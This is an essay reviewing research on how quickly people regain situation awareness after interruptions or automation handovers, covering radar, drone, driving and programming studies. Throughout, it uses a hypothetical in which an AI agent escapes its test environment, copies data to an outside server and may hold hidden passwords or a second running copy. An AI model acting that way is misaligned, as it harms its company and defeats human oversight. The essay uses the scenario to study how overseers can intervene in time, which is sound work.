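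The table did well partly because of how it was tested. It listed the same changes that participants had to report, so they could more or less copy their answers from it, and they had no other work to do. Smallman, one of the experimenters, had also devised the table. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to decide in advance which changes are significant. St. John and Smallman think simple rules can do this in many settings, which is plausible for air defence because threatening aircraft behave in fairly well-known ways. At an AI company, the engineer on shift, or an AI that summarised the logs, would list the changes since the director's first call, and the list's usefulness would depend on how well they judged what mattered.

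The best place for such information seems to depend on the task. In an earlier experiment that St. John and Smallman describe, people took 29 per cent longer to find critical changes when circles marked the changed aircraft on the map than when they had the table. The circles cluttered the map and did not show where to begin. But in a simulated mission, where the user follows messages from team members, people did better when new messages appeared on the map than when they had to open them. St. John and Smallman suggest that clutter may be worth tolerating when the user has just returned and only needs to catch up, but not during ordinary monitoring.

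### When the person has other work to do

In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015), 62 students defended a ship against aircraft on a simulated radar. They clicked on an aircraft, read five facts about it, such as its country of origin and whether it carried weapons, and classed it as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile. If it was hostile, they judged how soon it would arrive and fired a missile at it. In half of the four-minute scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while they answered three yes-or-no questions about the mission, as if a higher authority had asked for an update. An engineer handling an incident is in much the same position when a director calls for an update.

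A third of the students had only the radar. Another third also had a table of changes modelled on the one St. John and Smallman had tested, and the rest had a timeline showing how soon each aircraft would reach the ship. Earlier studies had found that both aids improved situation awareness, but in this experiment both slowed the return to the task. Students with no aid made their first mouse click 2.1 seconds after the interruption ended, compared with 2.6 seconds for those with the table and 3.0 for those with the timeline. Students with the timeline also defended the ship worse, whether or not there was an interruption, and those with the table reported a heavier mental load.

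In the first three seconds back, students spent only 4 to 6 per cent of the time looking at the aid, whether a table or a timeline, but they looked at the rest of the screen differently when they had one. Without an aid, most first glances went to the outer part of the radar and the students' eyes moved more between areas, whereas with one they looked at the centre of the radar and mostly stayed there. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that the extra display added to the workload and that people under heavy load narrow their attention. The eye movements fit this explanation, but it is still odd that a display people barely looked at would burden them so much.

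The two experiments on change lists conflict less than they seem to, because a list probably helps most when a lot has changed. Hodgetts and colleagues let no aircraft turn hostile during the interruption or within 20 seconds before or after it, to measure the break in concentration by itself, so the table had little of importance to show. In the earlier experiment, participants had five or six changes to report after each long interruption, and finding them was their only task.

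As in the tank game, the students were still recovering after the first click. They normally took four to five seconds to deal with one aircraft and move on to the next, but they were slower in the first 20 seconds after an interruption. In the next 20 seconds, those with no aid were back to their usual speed, while those with an aid still tended to be slower. For about 40 seconds after the interruption, all three groups fixed their eyes on each spot more briefly than usual, which Hodgetts and colleagues interpret as a sign that the students were rapidly taking in the scene. They conclude that the effects of an interruption can last up to a minute, even though nothing important had happened while the students were away.

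### Slower returns and better decisions

Acting later after an interruption is worse only if an earlier action would have been as good. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore looked at both speed and quality when nine students supervised four simulated drones. Six times in 35 minutes, a student went to the room next door, spent about two minutes finding places on an online map, and came back to a situation that called for a decision. All the students had a log of messages with the critical ones in red, much like the chat channel engineers use to follow an incident. Some also had a timeline of past events and could click on an event's icon to see the map as it had been at that moment. Others could also play back past events at about ten times normal speed.

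Some of the decisions required only the present map, while others depended on what had happened during the absence. In one of the latter, a danger zone had appeared across a drone's route, and the student could send the drone round it to the north or the south. North was better because the zone had been drifting south while the student was away. A student who looked only at the present map could see where the zone was and that it threatened the drone, but would have no basis for predicting where it was going.

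Recovery time did not differ reliably between the aids and the plain message log, but with about three students per group, the experiment could have detected only a huge difference. Students with a timeline noticed 90 per cent of the events that happened while they were away, against 75 per cent for those with only the log. Scott and colleagues report that the aids also improved the simple decisions, but the p-value was 0.102, just above their lenient threshold of 0.1. The aids made no detectable difference to the complex decisions. Scott and colleagues thought the timeline gave too little help in relating past events to the current situation. They also found it cluttered, because students relied on the icons for targets and danger zones but hardly used those for the drones' routine status.

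Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, built a new timeline for a commander who oversees a team of drone operators protecting troops on the ground. It let the commander bring up the details of a past event on the main map. People took longer to recover from interruptions with the timeline, but they made more accurate decisions, especially in complex situations. Participants with military experience tended to benefit less, perhaps because they already knew what to look for.

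Judged only by resumption lag, this timeline was a failure. Whether an approver should want one depends on how much time she has. With ten minutes left, she can easily take some of that time to find out what has happened, but with thirty seconds she may not be able to.

| Aid | Tested by | Speed after the return | What people noticed or decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant replay | St. John and colleagues | Slower than no aid | No fewer misses than with no aid |
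| Replay with markers | St. John and colleagues | About the same | Fewer misses |
| Markers on the live map | St. John and colleagues | About the same | Few misses, but the most errors |
| List of changes | St. John and colleagues | Much faster | No misses, fewest errors |
| List of changes | Hodgetts and colleagues | First click 0.4 seconds later | Ship's defence possibly worse |
| Timeline of approaching aircraft | Hodgetts and colleagues | First click 0.8 seconds later | Ship's defence worse |
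| Timeline of past events, with replay | Scott and colleagues | No reliable difference | More events noticed, complex decisions no better |
| Timeline of past events, linked to the map | Wan and colleagues | Slower | Better decisions, especially complex ones |

The replays and lists of changes start from the moment the person left, so they suit someone who understood the situation up to then. When the engineer rings at five, a short list of what the agent has done since his first call would work well for the director, but such a list would have been much less useful to her at three. A report that traffic to an outside server has risen tenfold since twenty to three means little to someone who doesn't know what the server is, what the agent was supposed to be doing or how much traffic is normal.

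## Taking over from automation: the out-of-the-loop experiments and automated cars

In the experiments with moving dots and simulated aircraft, people did the task themselves until the screen went blank, so they had an old mental picture to update when it came back. Someone supervising automation may have no such picture, even after watching the display the whole time. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied what happens when such a person suddenly has to make the decisions.

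Their participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. When the system failed, they had to continue without it, and those with low situation awareness took longer to decide. Decision time included both orienting and deciding, so it can't show which of the two slowed down. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working.

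Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations. People who supervise a machine may get bored or trust it too much, lose their skills, or get different feedback than they would from doing the job. The results pointed mainly to a shift from active to passive processing of information. An accountant who adds up a column of expenses will probably notice an odd hotel bill, but if she only initials the finished total, she may miss it even with the same column in front of her. If Endsley and Kiris are right, telling a supervisor to watch more closely may not help much, because she still isn't working anything out.

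In her slides on automation, Endsley divides the problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding what state it is in. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, a mistake they would have had to detect for themselves. The director at the AI company does not have to detect the failure, because the engineer has already phoned her, but she still has to work out what state the system is in.

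### Does more automation always cost awareness?

A later experiment on a control task, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had a similar result. People recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues then pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014) to look for a general pattern.

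They ranked systems by degree of automation. The degree rises when software takes over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action as well as gathering information, or does more of the work within a stage. A monitor that lists unusual network traffic has a low degree of automation. One that recommends shutting down a cluster has a higher degree, and one that shuts the cluster down unless somebody objects has an even higher degree. Across the experiments, more automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but also with lower situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed.

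Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this trade-off carries over to complex workplaces, and their findings from realistic plant simulations went against it. In a reply to Kaber, who had defended predictions based on levels of automation, they expressed reservations about using experimental data to predict human performance in any reasonably complex system. They shared the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. They would rather study such workplaces directly and base design principles on what they find.

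The objection is a good one, but it applies just as much to using findings from plants to predict what happens at an AI company. Plant operators learn one installation and follow it for whole shifts, so they may stay involved in ways that someone supervising dozens of AI agents does not. It is therefore unclear how far out of the loop the engineer on shift will be when an alarm sounds. The dispute matters less for the director, because she was asleep and had stopped following events.

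### Hands before understanding

Many of the measurements of how long people need to take over from automation come from studies of automated cars. Most of these studies simulate cars in which the driver may read or play a game while the car drives, but must take over when a warning sounds. Designers therefore need to know how early to sound the warning.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite a simulator study by Gold and colleagues in which drivers looked up from their other task 0.5 seconds after a warning on average, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about 3. Drivers warned 5 seconds before they would have hit a stationary object braked and steered more abruptly than those warned 7 seconds before. In another study, by Mok and colleagues, few drivers got through a hazardous situation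 safely with 2 seconds' warning, while those with 5 or 8 seconds drove considerably more safely.

In the doctoral thesis *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu (2020) notes that some studies have measured takeover times as short as one second, and considers this too short to build situation awareness. In one experiment Lu cites, drivers acted quickly while their awareness was still impaired. A review of 129 experiments found that drivers take over faster when the situation is more urgent, but this doesn't show that they regain situation awareness faster.

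Even people who keep watching react later when the automation is driving. In *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?*, Merat and Jamson (2009) tested 39 drivers in a simulator on two similar stretches of road. The drivers controlled the car themselves on one stretch. On the other, they took their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, but the researchers reminded them to oversee the driving at all times. The car in front braked hard three times on each stretch, and a clue, such as a traffic light turning amber, came three seconds before each braking.

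People braked 0.4 seconds after the car in front when driving themselves and 1.9 seconds after it when the automation was driving. Measured from the first clue, they took about 3.4 seconds when driving themselves and 4.9 with automation. The smallest gap to the car in front shrank from 2.5 seconds to 1.6 under automation. When another vehicle pulled out from a side road, almost all of the drivers using automation braked only after an alarm sounded.

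Merat and Jamson concluded that automation reduced situation awareness, but added that drivers may also have trusted the system too much. Excessive trust seems at least as likely an explanation. The drivers knew that an alarm would sound if the automation could not handle a situation, and it had handled several gentle stops between the three hard ones. A driver who saw the amber light, understood it and waited for the car to brake would have scored the same as one who never saw it.

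In their review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), De Winter and colleagues concluded that drivers' situation awareness deteriorates, compared with manual driving, when they do other tasks while the car drives. The evidence is less settled for partly automated cars, whose drivers must keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on, and researchers disagreed about whether it changed drivers' workload.

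### What a driver knows after one second and after twenty

You can't tell from a driver's reaction time when she understood the road. Lu and colleagues (2017) instead controlled how long people could look at the road and then tested what they knew about the traffic. The 34 participants, who came from an engineering university, watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway as seen from the driver's seat. The clips showed four or six other cars and included three mirrors. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked each as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own car.

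People learned different things at different speeds. They got no better at placing cars in the correct lane after 3 seconds. The error in the number of cars shrank most in the first 7 seconds. That figure is slightly optimistic, because counting also improved moderately between 7 and 20 seconds, though the improvement only just missed the researchers' strict test of significance. The error in the cars' positions shrank most in the first 12 seconds. Judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest clip, so the experiment could not show how long they take to level off.

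Lu and colleagues also checked whether some clips were simply easier. They showed two groups of participants the same 24 endings, but for each ending, one group's clip started earlier. The group with the longer clip judged speeds better in 23 of the 24 cases.

Speed probably takes longest because nobody can see it at a glance. The participant's own car travelled at 28 metres per second, about 100 kilometres per hour, and the others were at most 2.5 metres per second faster or slower. A car closing at that rate comes 7.5 metres nearer in 3 seconds, which is hard to notice if it started 80 metres behind. In 20 seconds it comes 50 metres nearer. Viewers have to find the cars before they can follow them, and their eye movements fitted this order. In the first few seconds they divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. Later they looked more at the road and switched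 to the mirrors less often.

People were poor judges of whether they had seen enough. Those who said the clip had been too short did not do noticeably worse on the plan than those who felt they had had plenty of time. In a small pilot study, seven people stopped the clip when they felt they could safely take over, and generally considered 12 seconds enough, but people in the main experiment were still getting better at judging speeds at that point.

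Lu and colleagues think their times may be too short for real drivers. Nobody in the experiment was drowsy or had to put down a phone, the cars never braked or changed lanes, and participants knew what they would be tested on. But the times could also be too long, because the small screen and having to draw a plan from memory could have made the task harder than looking through a windscreen.

### Right decisions without a full picture

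Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, repeated the experiment with an emergency. They showed 32 students clips, some of which ended about 20 metres behind a car that had braked to a halt, less than a second from a crash at 100 kilometres per hour. Participants had up to five seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking and doing nothing, and then rebuilt the scene on a plan as before.

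The emergency hardly affected how well people rebuilt the scene, except in the one-second clips. At the end of those clips, only 10 per cent of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror, compared with 48 per cent when there was no hazard, probably because the others had fixed on the stationary car.

It made a bigger difference to decisions. With clips of 3 to 9 seconds, people were right about 95 per cent of the time when nothing was wrong and 75 to 80 per cent of the time when they had to act. Longer clips barely helped, because the cars that blocked the escape lanes became apparent only at the end. Many of the wrong answers were to brake, which would have made the crash less severe but not prevented it. Choosing took about two seconds on average, on top of the time spent watching.

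How well participants understood the traffic was only loosely related to how well they decided what to do. Those who placed the cars more accurately did not make better decisions, although those who judged speeds more accurately tended to. In one set of clips a car blocked the left lane, so the correct answer was to swerve right. Participants chose this 90 times, but in 31 per cent of those cases they did not place a car close by on the left.

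Perhaps they had seen the car but forgotten it while drawing the plan, or put it too far away, since Lu and colleagues counted a car as close only if the participant placed it within 15 metres of their own. But some people may have swerved right because the right lane looked empty, without checking the left one. The director can likewise order a shutdown and turn out to be right, but if she can't say what would have happened otherwise, her decision was not informed by the definition used here.

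### Hazards that have not appeared yet

The stationary car was in plain view, but some dangers are still hidden when the driver takes over, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. Researchers call these latent hazards. A driver who looks towards the gap behind the van has understood that someone could be there, which she could not tell from the visible cars alone.

Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, tested how much warning drivers need to anticipate such hazards. While the simulated car drove itself, participants did another task for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. A warning told them to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard appeared. A comparison group drove manually throughout. The researchers used an eye tracker to see who spotted the hazards. The manual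 drivers detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than those with 4 seconds' warning, and drivers taking over needed at least 8 seconds' warning to do as well.

Vlakveld and colleagues ran a similar study with 50 people who played a game on a tablet for much of a 45-minute simulated drive with eight latent hazards. Half the participants got 4 seconds' warning before they had to drive, and the other half got 6 seconds. The first group looked at 29 per cent of the hazards and the second at 47 per cent. The study had no group that drove manually, so it can't show how many hazards an attentive driver would have missed. Participants may also have looked at a hazard without understanding it.

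Latent hazards are the better comparison for an AI incident. A driver looks at a parked van because she knows from experience that a pedestrian may step out from behind it. The director can read on a screen which server the agent is sending data to now, but a password it has not used yet or a second copy running elsewhere is harder to see, and she will look for these only if she knows that such things happen.

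### When nobody has to hurry

In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who could take over in their own time, with no emergency on the road, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds after the request. A warning that suits the average driver would therefore be too short for many others. Pampel, Large and colleagues recount in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* that drivers who had been reading took longer to take over but then steered no less steadily. Eriksson and Stanton's response times show when drivers were willing to take the wheel, but not what they knew when they did.

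Tan and Zhang (2021), in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, tested what drivers knew when they felt ready to take over. Thirty people played a game on their phones while a video showed a simulated car driving itself along a motorway. A voice told them to take over for the next exit, which was 6 to 60 seconds ahead, and they pressed a key when they felt ready. The video then stopped and they answered questions about their own speed and indicators and about two cars in front. For each of these, one question tested whether they had perceived a fact, one whether they understood what it meant, and one whether they knew what they now had to do.

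| Warning before the exit | Right answers on perceiving (level 1) | On meaning (level 2) | On what to do next (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 10 s | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| 16 s | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| 18 s | 88% | 75% | 71% |
| 30 s | 81% | 67% | 77% |
| 60 s | 80% | 56% | 66% |

Perception improved with longer warnings up to about 18 seconds and then levelled off. The other two levels of situation awareness showed no clear trend, and people given a minute's warning got barely more than half the questions about meaning right. Several of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so that score is not much better than guessing.

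Part of the reason may be that people did not use the extra time. A longer warning let them take over later but did not make them wait, and someone who pressed the key early in a one-minute warning answered questions about the road at a point when the other cars might not yet have signalled. Tan and Zhang allowed for this in their statistical analysis and found that one-minute warnings improved all three levels compared with some of the shortest ones. They recommended 16 to 60 seconds, mainly because it helps drivers perceive what they need. That is longer than the 7 to 12 seconds Lu and colleagues had found for the layout of the traffic. Tan and Zhang attributed the difference to their more demanding task, in which participants had to leave a game, work out several things at once and decide when to act.

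Pampel and colleagues had 16 drivers take control after a fixed handover of 5 or 50 seconds, with or without playing a tablet game beforehand, and studied their first minute of driving. After the 50-second handover, drivers controlled their speed better and seemed to understand the traffic better. The length of the handover did not affect their eye movements while driving. Oddly, during the first 10 seconds, drivers who had not been playing the game steered worse than those who had.

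Steering may take longer to recover than any of these measures of knowledge. According to Pampel and colleagues, a 2014 simulator study by Merat and others found that drivers could need up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car, and needed less time if they expected the handover. That time should not count as orientation time, because drivers also have to get used to the feel of the wheel again. A director who only has to say yes or no has no similar adjustment to make, although the engineer who types the commands might.

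Lu's thesis describes a way to give drivers more time. In a simulator experiment, 41 drivers each tried two systems. One sent a monitoring request 12 seconds before the car reached a pedestrian crossing, asking the driver only to watch the road. If pedestrians then stepped out, a second warning told the driver to take over, 5 seconds before the car would have hit them. The other system gave only the warning to take over. The monitoring request got drivers to look at the road, and they took over better and found the task less taxing. Much of the benefit probably came from the extra seconds, but the designers could send the request that early because a false alarm required only a glance from the driver. A company could likewise wake its director when something first looks wrong and ask her to start reading before anyone knows whether a decision will be necessary, though she might stop reading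 if this happened every week.

### Why an approver will need longer

These studies timed different people to different endpoints, but together they give a rough order in which drivers regain their abilities.

| What the driver has regained | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | Gold and colleagues |
| The number of cars around her | about 7 s | Lu and colleagues |
| An eye for hidden hazards as good as that of drivers in control | at least 8 s | Samuel and colleagues |
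| The positions of the cars | about 12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| The visible facts needed to leave a motorway | about 18 s | Tan and Zhang |
| The speeds of the cars | 20 s or more | Lu and colleagues |

The gap between the first row and the last is more than 18 seconds.

For an uninvolved approver, these times are a minimum. The driver can find everything she needs in the windscreen, the mirrors or the dashboard, whereas the director has to piece her situation together from logs, dashboards and the engineer's account, and some of the facts may not be on any screen. The driver's situation is also familiar. Participants in the 2017 experiment had held a licence for five years on average, and they knew without thinking what a car can do and how hard it can brake. The director may know the cluster well and still have no idea how an agent behaves after it has found a way out of its test environment.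 The driver also has less to take in, with only four to six cars and a handful of possible manoeuvres.

A good briefing saves the director from having to search for the facts, but listening to it would use up most of these times. The voice in Tan and Zhang's experiment spoke at about 150 words a minute, which is 20 words in 8 seconds and 50 words in 20 seconds. In 20 words, the engineer could tell her that an agent is sending data to an unknown server and that he wants to shut down the cluster, but not what the agent was supposed to be doing, what the shutdown would destroy or what will happen if she refuses.

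The extra time the director needs will depend on the incident. Even on the motorway, Lu and colleagues found that six cars were harder to place than four and that distant cars were harder to judge than near ones. They declined to recommend a general warning time for cars because the time a driver needs depends strongly on how complex the traffic is.

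## Programmers and office workers: recovery measured in minutes

After an interruption, a driver can see most of what she needs through the windscreen, but an analyst returning to a half-finished report or a programmer returning to half-changed code has to open files and read them. Researchers who have followed such people at work count the delays in minutes. The best-known figure is 23 minutes, but it does not measure recovery time.

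### Where the 23 minutes come from

A popular claim is that people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to fully regain their focus after an interruption. *23 Minutes to regain focus* (NZ Skeptics, 2023) describes a search for the source of the number, which a surprising number of websites had copied. It also questions what "fully" means, since a slow return to 100 per cent would hardly matter if someone had 95 per cent of her focus back within a minute.

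The 23-minute figure seems to come from an interview that Gloria Mark, who studies office work at the University of California, Irvine, gave to Gallup. The News & Advance, a newspaper, dates the interview to 2006. Mark said that people resumed 81.9 per cent of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and that they worked on about two other tasks in between. When those tasks are left out, readers can mistake the figure for the time a brain needs to recover. *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, on UC Irvine's own website, states that people need over 23 minutes to fully regain focus on the original task.

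Mark was describing 36 people whom researchers had followed for three days. *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports very similar results for 24 people, who were probably among the 36. The 24 were managers, analysts and software developers at a company that handled computing and accounts for bond managers. An observer sat with each person and timed every phone call, document and conversation to the second. The researchers grouped these events into "working spheres", each covering everything a person did towards one purpose, such as fixing a fault for a client. They counted a sphere as interrupted if the person left it unfinished for another one, whether because of a phone call or by choice.

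People resumed 77.2 per cent of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, so a few very long absences must have raised the average, and many people probably returned much sooner. They worked in an average of 2.26 other spheres before returning. A stretch of work in one sphere lasted about 11 minutes, so 2.26 stretches would take about 25 minutes and account for nearly the whole gap. This estimate is rough because the 11 minutes exclude personal breaks and general admin.

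Suppose an analyst is writing a report when a client phones. She spends twelve minutes on the client's problem and eleven on a colleague's spreadsheet before reopening the report. An observer timing her return to the report records 23 minutes. That doesn't include orientation time, the period she then needs to find her place, which may be five seconds or half an hour.

The figures for different kinds of return also make more sense as time away. When people went back to their work unprompted, they did so after 21 minutes on average, but when a colleague's call or visit sent them back, they returned after 62 minutes. That difference probably depends more on when the colleague got in touch than on how quickly people think.

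These workers did have some trouble finding their place again. One told the researchers that people forget what they were working on, do something else for a while and then remember. Another sometimes reran a test because he had forgotten running it. Mark and colleagues point out that a cursor blinking after the last typed word can take someone straight back to her sentence, but if she has opened other windows since, she may not even remember which document she was in. They did not measure how long any of this took. According to Columbia Magazine's *Can't Concentrate?*, Mark's later counts had office workers switching every 2.5 minutes in 2004 and every 45 seconds in 2022, so even the time away may be different now.

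### An experiment in which interrupted people were faster

A later laboratory study, *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), timed 48 people, mostly German students, as they played a personnel manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. In each of three rounds, they answered twelve emails as quickly, correctly and politely as they could. In two rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes with a question, either about personnel or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party of 240.

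Excluding the time spent on the supervisor, people took 20.3 minutes to answer twelve emails when interrupted with related questions, 20.6 with unrelated ones and 22.8 with none. Interrupted people made no more errors and were just as polite, though their emails were slightly shorter. They rated their stress at over 9 on a 20-point scale, against 7 without interruptions. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for the time they will lose. The 22.8 minutes is the time people took to answer all twelve emails without interruptions, a different measure from the widely quoted 23 minutes to return to an interrupted task.

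The experiment does not rule out a delay in finding one's place after an interruption. Mark and colleagues say participants may have worked slowly just after each interruption and then rushed to make up the time, but they did not measure working speed finely enough to tell. The emails were also about 30 words long and took under two minutes each, so participants had very little context to recover.

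### Returning after an alert

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, came closer to measuring the return to a task. They used software to log 2,267 hours of computer activity over two weeks by 27 Microsoft employees, including programmers, managers, researchers and administrators. The logs showed which windows were open, which one was in use and when an email or instant message alert arrived. If a person switched to the email or message program within 15 seconds of an alert, Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that the alert was the reason. By this test, people responded at once to 41 per cent of email alerts and 71 per cent of message alerts.

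The researchers divided the time after an alert into two phases. In the first, the diversion, people dealt with the message and then often drifted into other programs. This phase lasted 9 minutes and 33 seconds on average after an email alert and 8 minutes after an instant message, and it ended when people returned to any of the programs they had left. People had typically left three windows of work, so returning to one did not mean they had resumed working. The second phase, resumption, lasted until they had spent more than 15 seconds in the program they had left. For people who had responded to the alert at once, it took another 16 minutes and 33 seconds after an email and 10 minutes and 58 seconds after an instant message.

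An email alert therefore took people away from their work for about 26 minutes, close to what Mark and colleagues had measured by hand. Only in the second phase could people have spent much time reorienting themselves. They switched windows two to two and a half times a minute in that phase, compared with 0.84 times before the alert, which is consistent with looking for their place. Some pressed "undo" repeatedly to see what they had last done. Iqbal and Horvitz speculate that people were recovering their memories of the task and refocusing.

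But if someone worked on her spreadsheet for ten minutes before returning to her document, those ten minutes would also count towards the document's resumption phase. The 15-second rule can also end the phase too early, because a person can stare at a page for 15 seconds without remembering why she opened it. After 27 per cent of alerts, people were two hours into the second phase and had still not returned to the window they had been using just before the alert. Including those cases would make the averages at least 32 minutes, so the averages must either exclude them or measure the time taken to return to a different window.

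The logs support some of the laboratory findings. People took significantly longer to return to a window if other windows covered more than three quarters of it than if most of it was visible. In interviews, some said that seeing the window reminded them to go back. People also tended to finish a paragraph in the couple of seconds before they switched, much as the players in the tank game used their warning to prepare. Those who had been working in a window for 5 to 30 minutes before the alert typically resumed within 5 to 15 minutes of the second phase, but those who had spent less than 5 minutes there had a one in ten chance of not resuming within two hours.

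### What programmers do before they change anything

Programming is a good field for studying orientation time because programming software can record nearly every step. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions by 85 programmers. Most of the recordings came from 73 volunteers using Eclipse, and the rest from 12 developers at one company using Visual Studio. Both programs are code editors with tools for searching, testing and tracking code. Parnin and Rugaber treated any pause of 15 minutes or more as the end of a session. They measured the "edit lag", the time from the start of a session to the first change in the code.

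Programmers made their first change within a minute in only 10 per cent of the sessions that contained any changes, and after more than half an hour in about 30 per cent. Parnin and Rugaber also cite research by Solingen and others at software companies, where developers typically took 15 minutes to recover from an interruption.

In the Visual Studio recordings, programmers usually did not pick up where they had stopped. In 91 of 1,213 sessions (7.5 per cent), they went straight back to the last piece of code they had edited and changed it. In another 118, they looked elsewhere first and then returned to it. In the remaining 83 per cent, they made their first change somewhere else. Before changing anything, programmers typically visited 2 to 12 places in the code, with an average of 7.

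Programmers looked at other things less often. In the Eclipse recordings, they opened a list of assigned tasks or reported bugs in 9 per cent of sessions and the list of errors and warnings in another 9 per cent. In 4 per cent, they looked at the change history, the record of who altered the code, when and how, before making a change of their own. Parnin and Rugaber suggest that they wanted to see what colleagues had been doing or to remind themselves of their own last changes. The edit lag was over half an hour in three quarters of the sessions in which programmers opened one of the lists. The lists didn't necessarily slow them down, since someone who goes an hour without editing has more chances to open one.

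The recordings contain less information about running the program, which is often the quickest way to find out what half-changed code does. Parnin and Rugaber believe that programmers spent many of the longest lags debugging (running code to track down a fault), but they did not count it. They also could not see notes on paper, which probably matter a good deal. *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes, kept in several media. Few programmers seem to use the official tools for this. In November 2008, 11,206 Eclipse users viewed their task list, and 22 used the command for breaking a task into smaller ones. Someone taking over from a programmer who doesn't break tasks down will find the assignment on the list but not the step she had reached.

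### How much there is to read

Players of the tank game were back to their usual pace after about 15 seconds. Programmers take minutes for several reasons, and the largest is probably that they have so much to read.

A programmer might go to lunch halfway through fixing a rounding error in software that prints invoices. When she comes back, the cursor is still in the code that adds up the total. To change it safely, she has to know whether another part of the program has already added the tax, which other parts use the total, and which test failed that morning. The answers are in different files, and her screen shows one or two of them at a time. Like the display in the tank game, the files didn't change while she was away, but she can't take them in at a glance, and they never contained much of what she had worked out before lunch.

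The Visual Studio recordings fit this explanation. Programmers who continued with the last piece of code they had edited resumed work sooner than those who looked elsewhere first.

| First change within | Continuing the last piece of code edited | After looking at other places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 35% of sessions | 16% of sessions |
| 5 minutes | 57% | 41% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 63% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 81% |

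The groups seem to overlap, since more than half of the programmers who continued the last piece of code had also looked elsewhere first, so the real difference may be larger than the one in the table. But the comparison can't separate reading from thinking, because people facing a hard problem look at more files and also need longer to think it through. Parnin and Rugaber proposed an experiment to test whether complex code takes longer to resume. In a later paper, *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure* (2012), they argue that recovery takes programmers so much time and effort because their work is dense with information and human memory copes badly with interruptions.

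Rule, Tabard and Hollan, in *Using Visual Histories to Reconstruct the Mental Context of Suspended Activities*, likewise hold that work becomes harder to resume as it grows more complex or fades from memory. They found that people shown a series of small pictures of their own screen from earlier computer work could reconstruct in detail what they had been thinking. These pictures are a much richer cue than a blinking cursor, but they bring back memories only for someone who was there. The director would have to study pictures of the engineer's screen like any other evidence.

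Reading speed also limits how quickly even a skilled person can catch up. People read ordinary prose at about 250 words a minute. If the engineer's incident channel has grown to 3,000 words by the time he calls, the director needs twelve minutes to read it once. In the example at the start, the agent would finish copying the data in ten minutes. She can skim and risk skipping something important, or ask the engineer what matters and rely on his judgment. Logs are slower to read than prose, and she may have to look up what many of the names in them refer to.

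Apart from reading, the difference from the laboratory is partly due to the length of the interruptions. Most of the laboratory interruptions lasted less than a minute, whereas a gap between two programming sessions lasted at least 15 minutes and could last all night. The measures also differ, because the resumption lag can end when a player clicks on a tank to see how much fuel it has, while the edit lag ends when a programmer changes a line of code, usually with some idea of what the change will do. That makes the edit lag a better model than the resumption lag for an approver's decision.

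### What the logs leave out

The edit lag is still a poor measure of orientation time, mostly because it includes time spent on other things. The recordings don't show whether a programmer was resuming an old task or starting a new one, and much of the half hour before a first change may have been spent planning a new one. Parnin and Rugaber therefore regard their times as worst-case upper bounds. The pauses also may not have been interruptions, because the software recorded only what happened inside the programming tool. A programmer who spent 20 minutes reading about her problem on the web would appear to have taken a break, and would start the next session already well informed.

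As far as the recordings show, none of these people were in a hurry. In an emergency, a programmer would not answer her email first and would probably make her first change much sooner. She could not read much faster, though, so much of the time she saved would have to come from reading less.

The logs also don't record what anyone understood. A programmer may edit a line to see what happens before she understands the problem, or she may understand it in two minutes and spend twenty choosing a solution. Parnin and Rugaber had 7,492 sessions that lasted at least a minute, and 2,317 of them, almost a third, contained no edit. Some of those programmers may have read the code carefully and concluded that it needed no change, while others may have given up, and the recordings look the same in both cases. A company that tried to time its approvers from login records and opened files would have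 the same problem with every director who read for ten minutes and then rejected the request.

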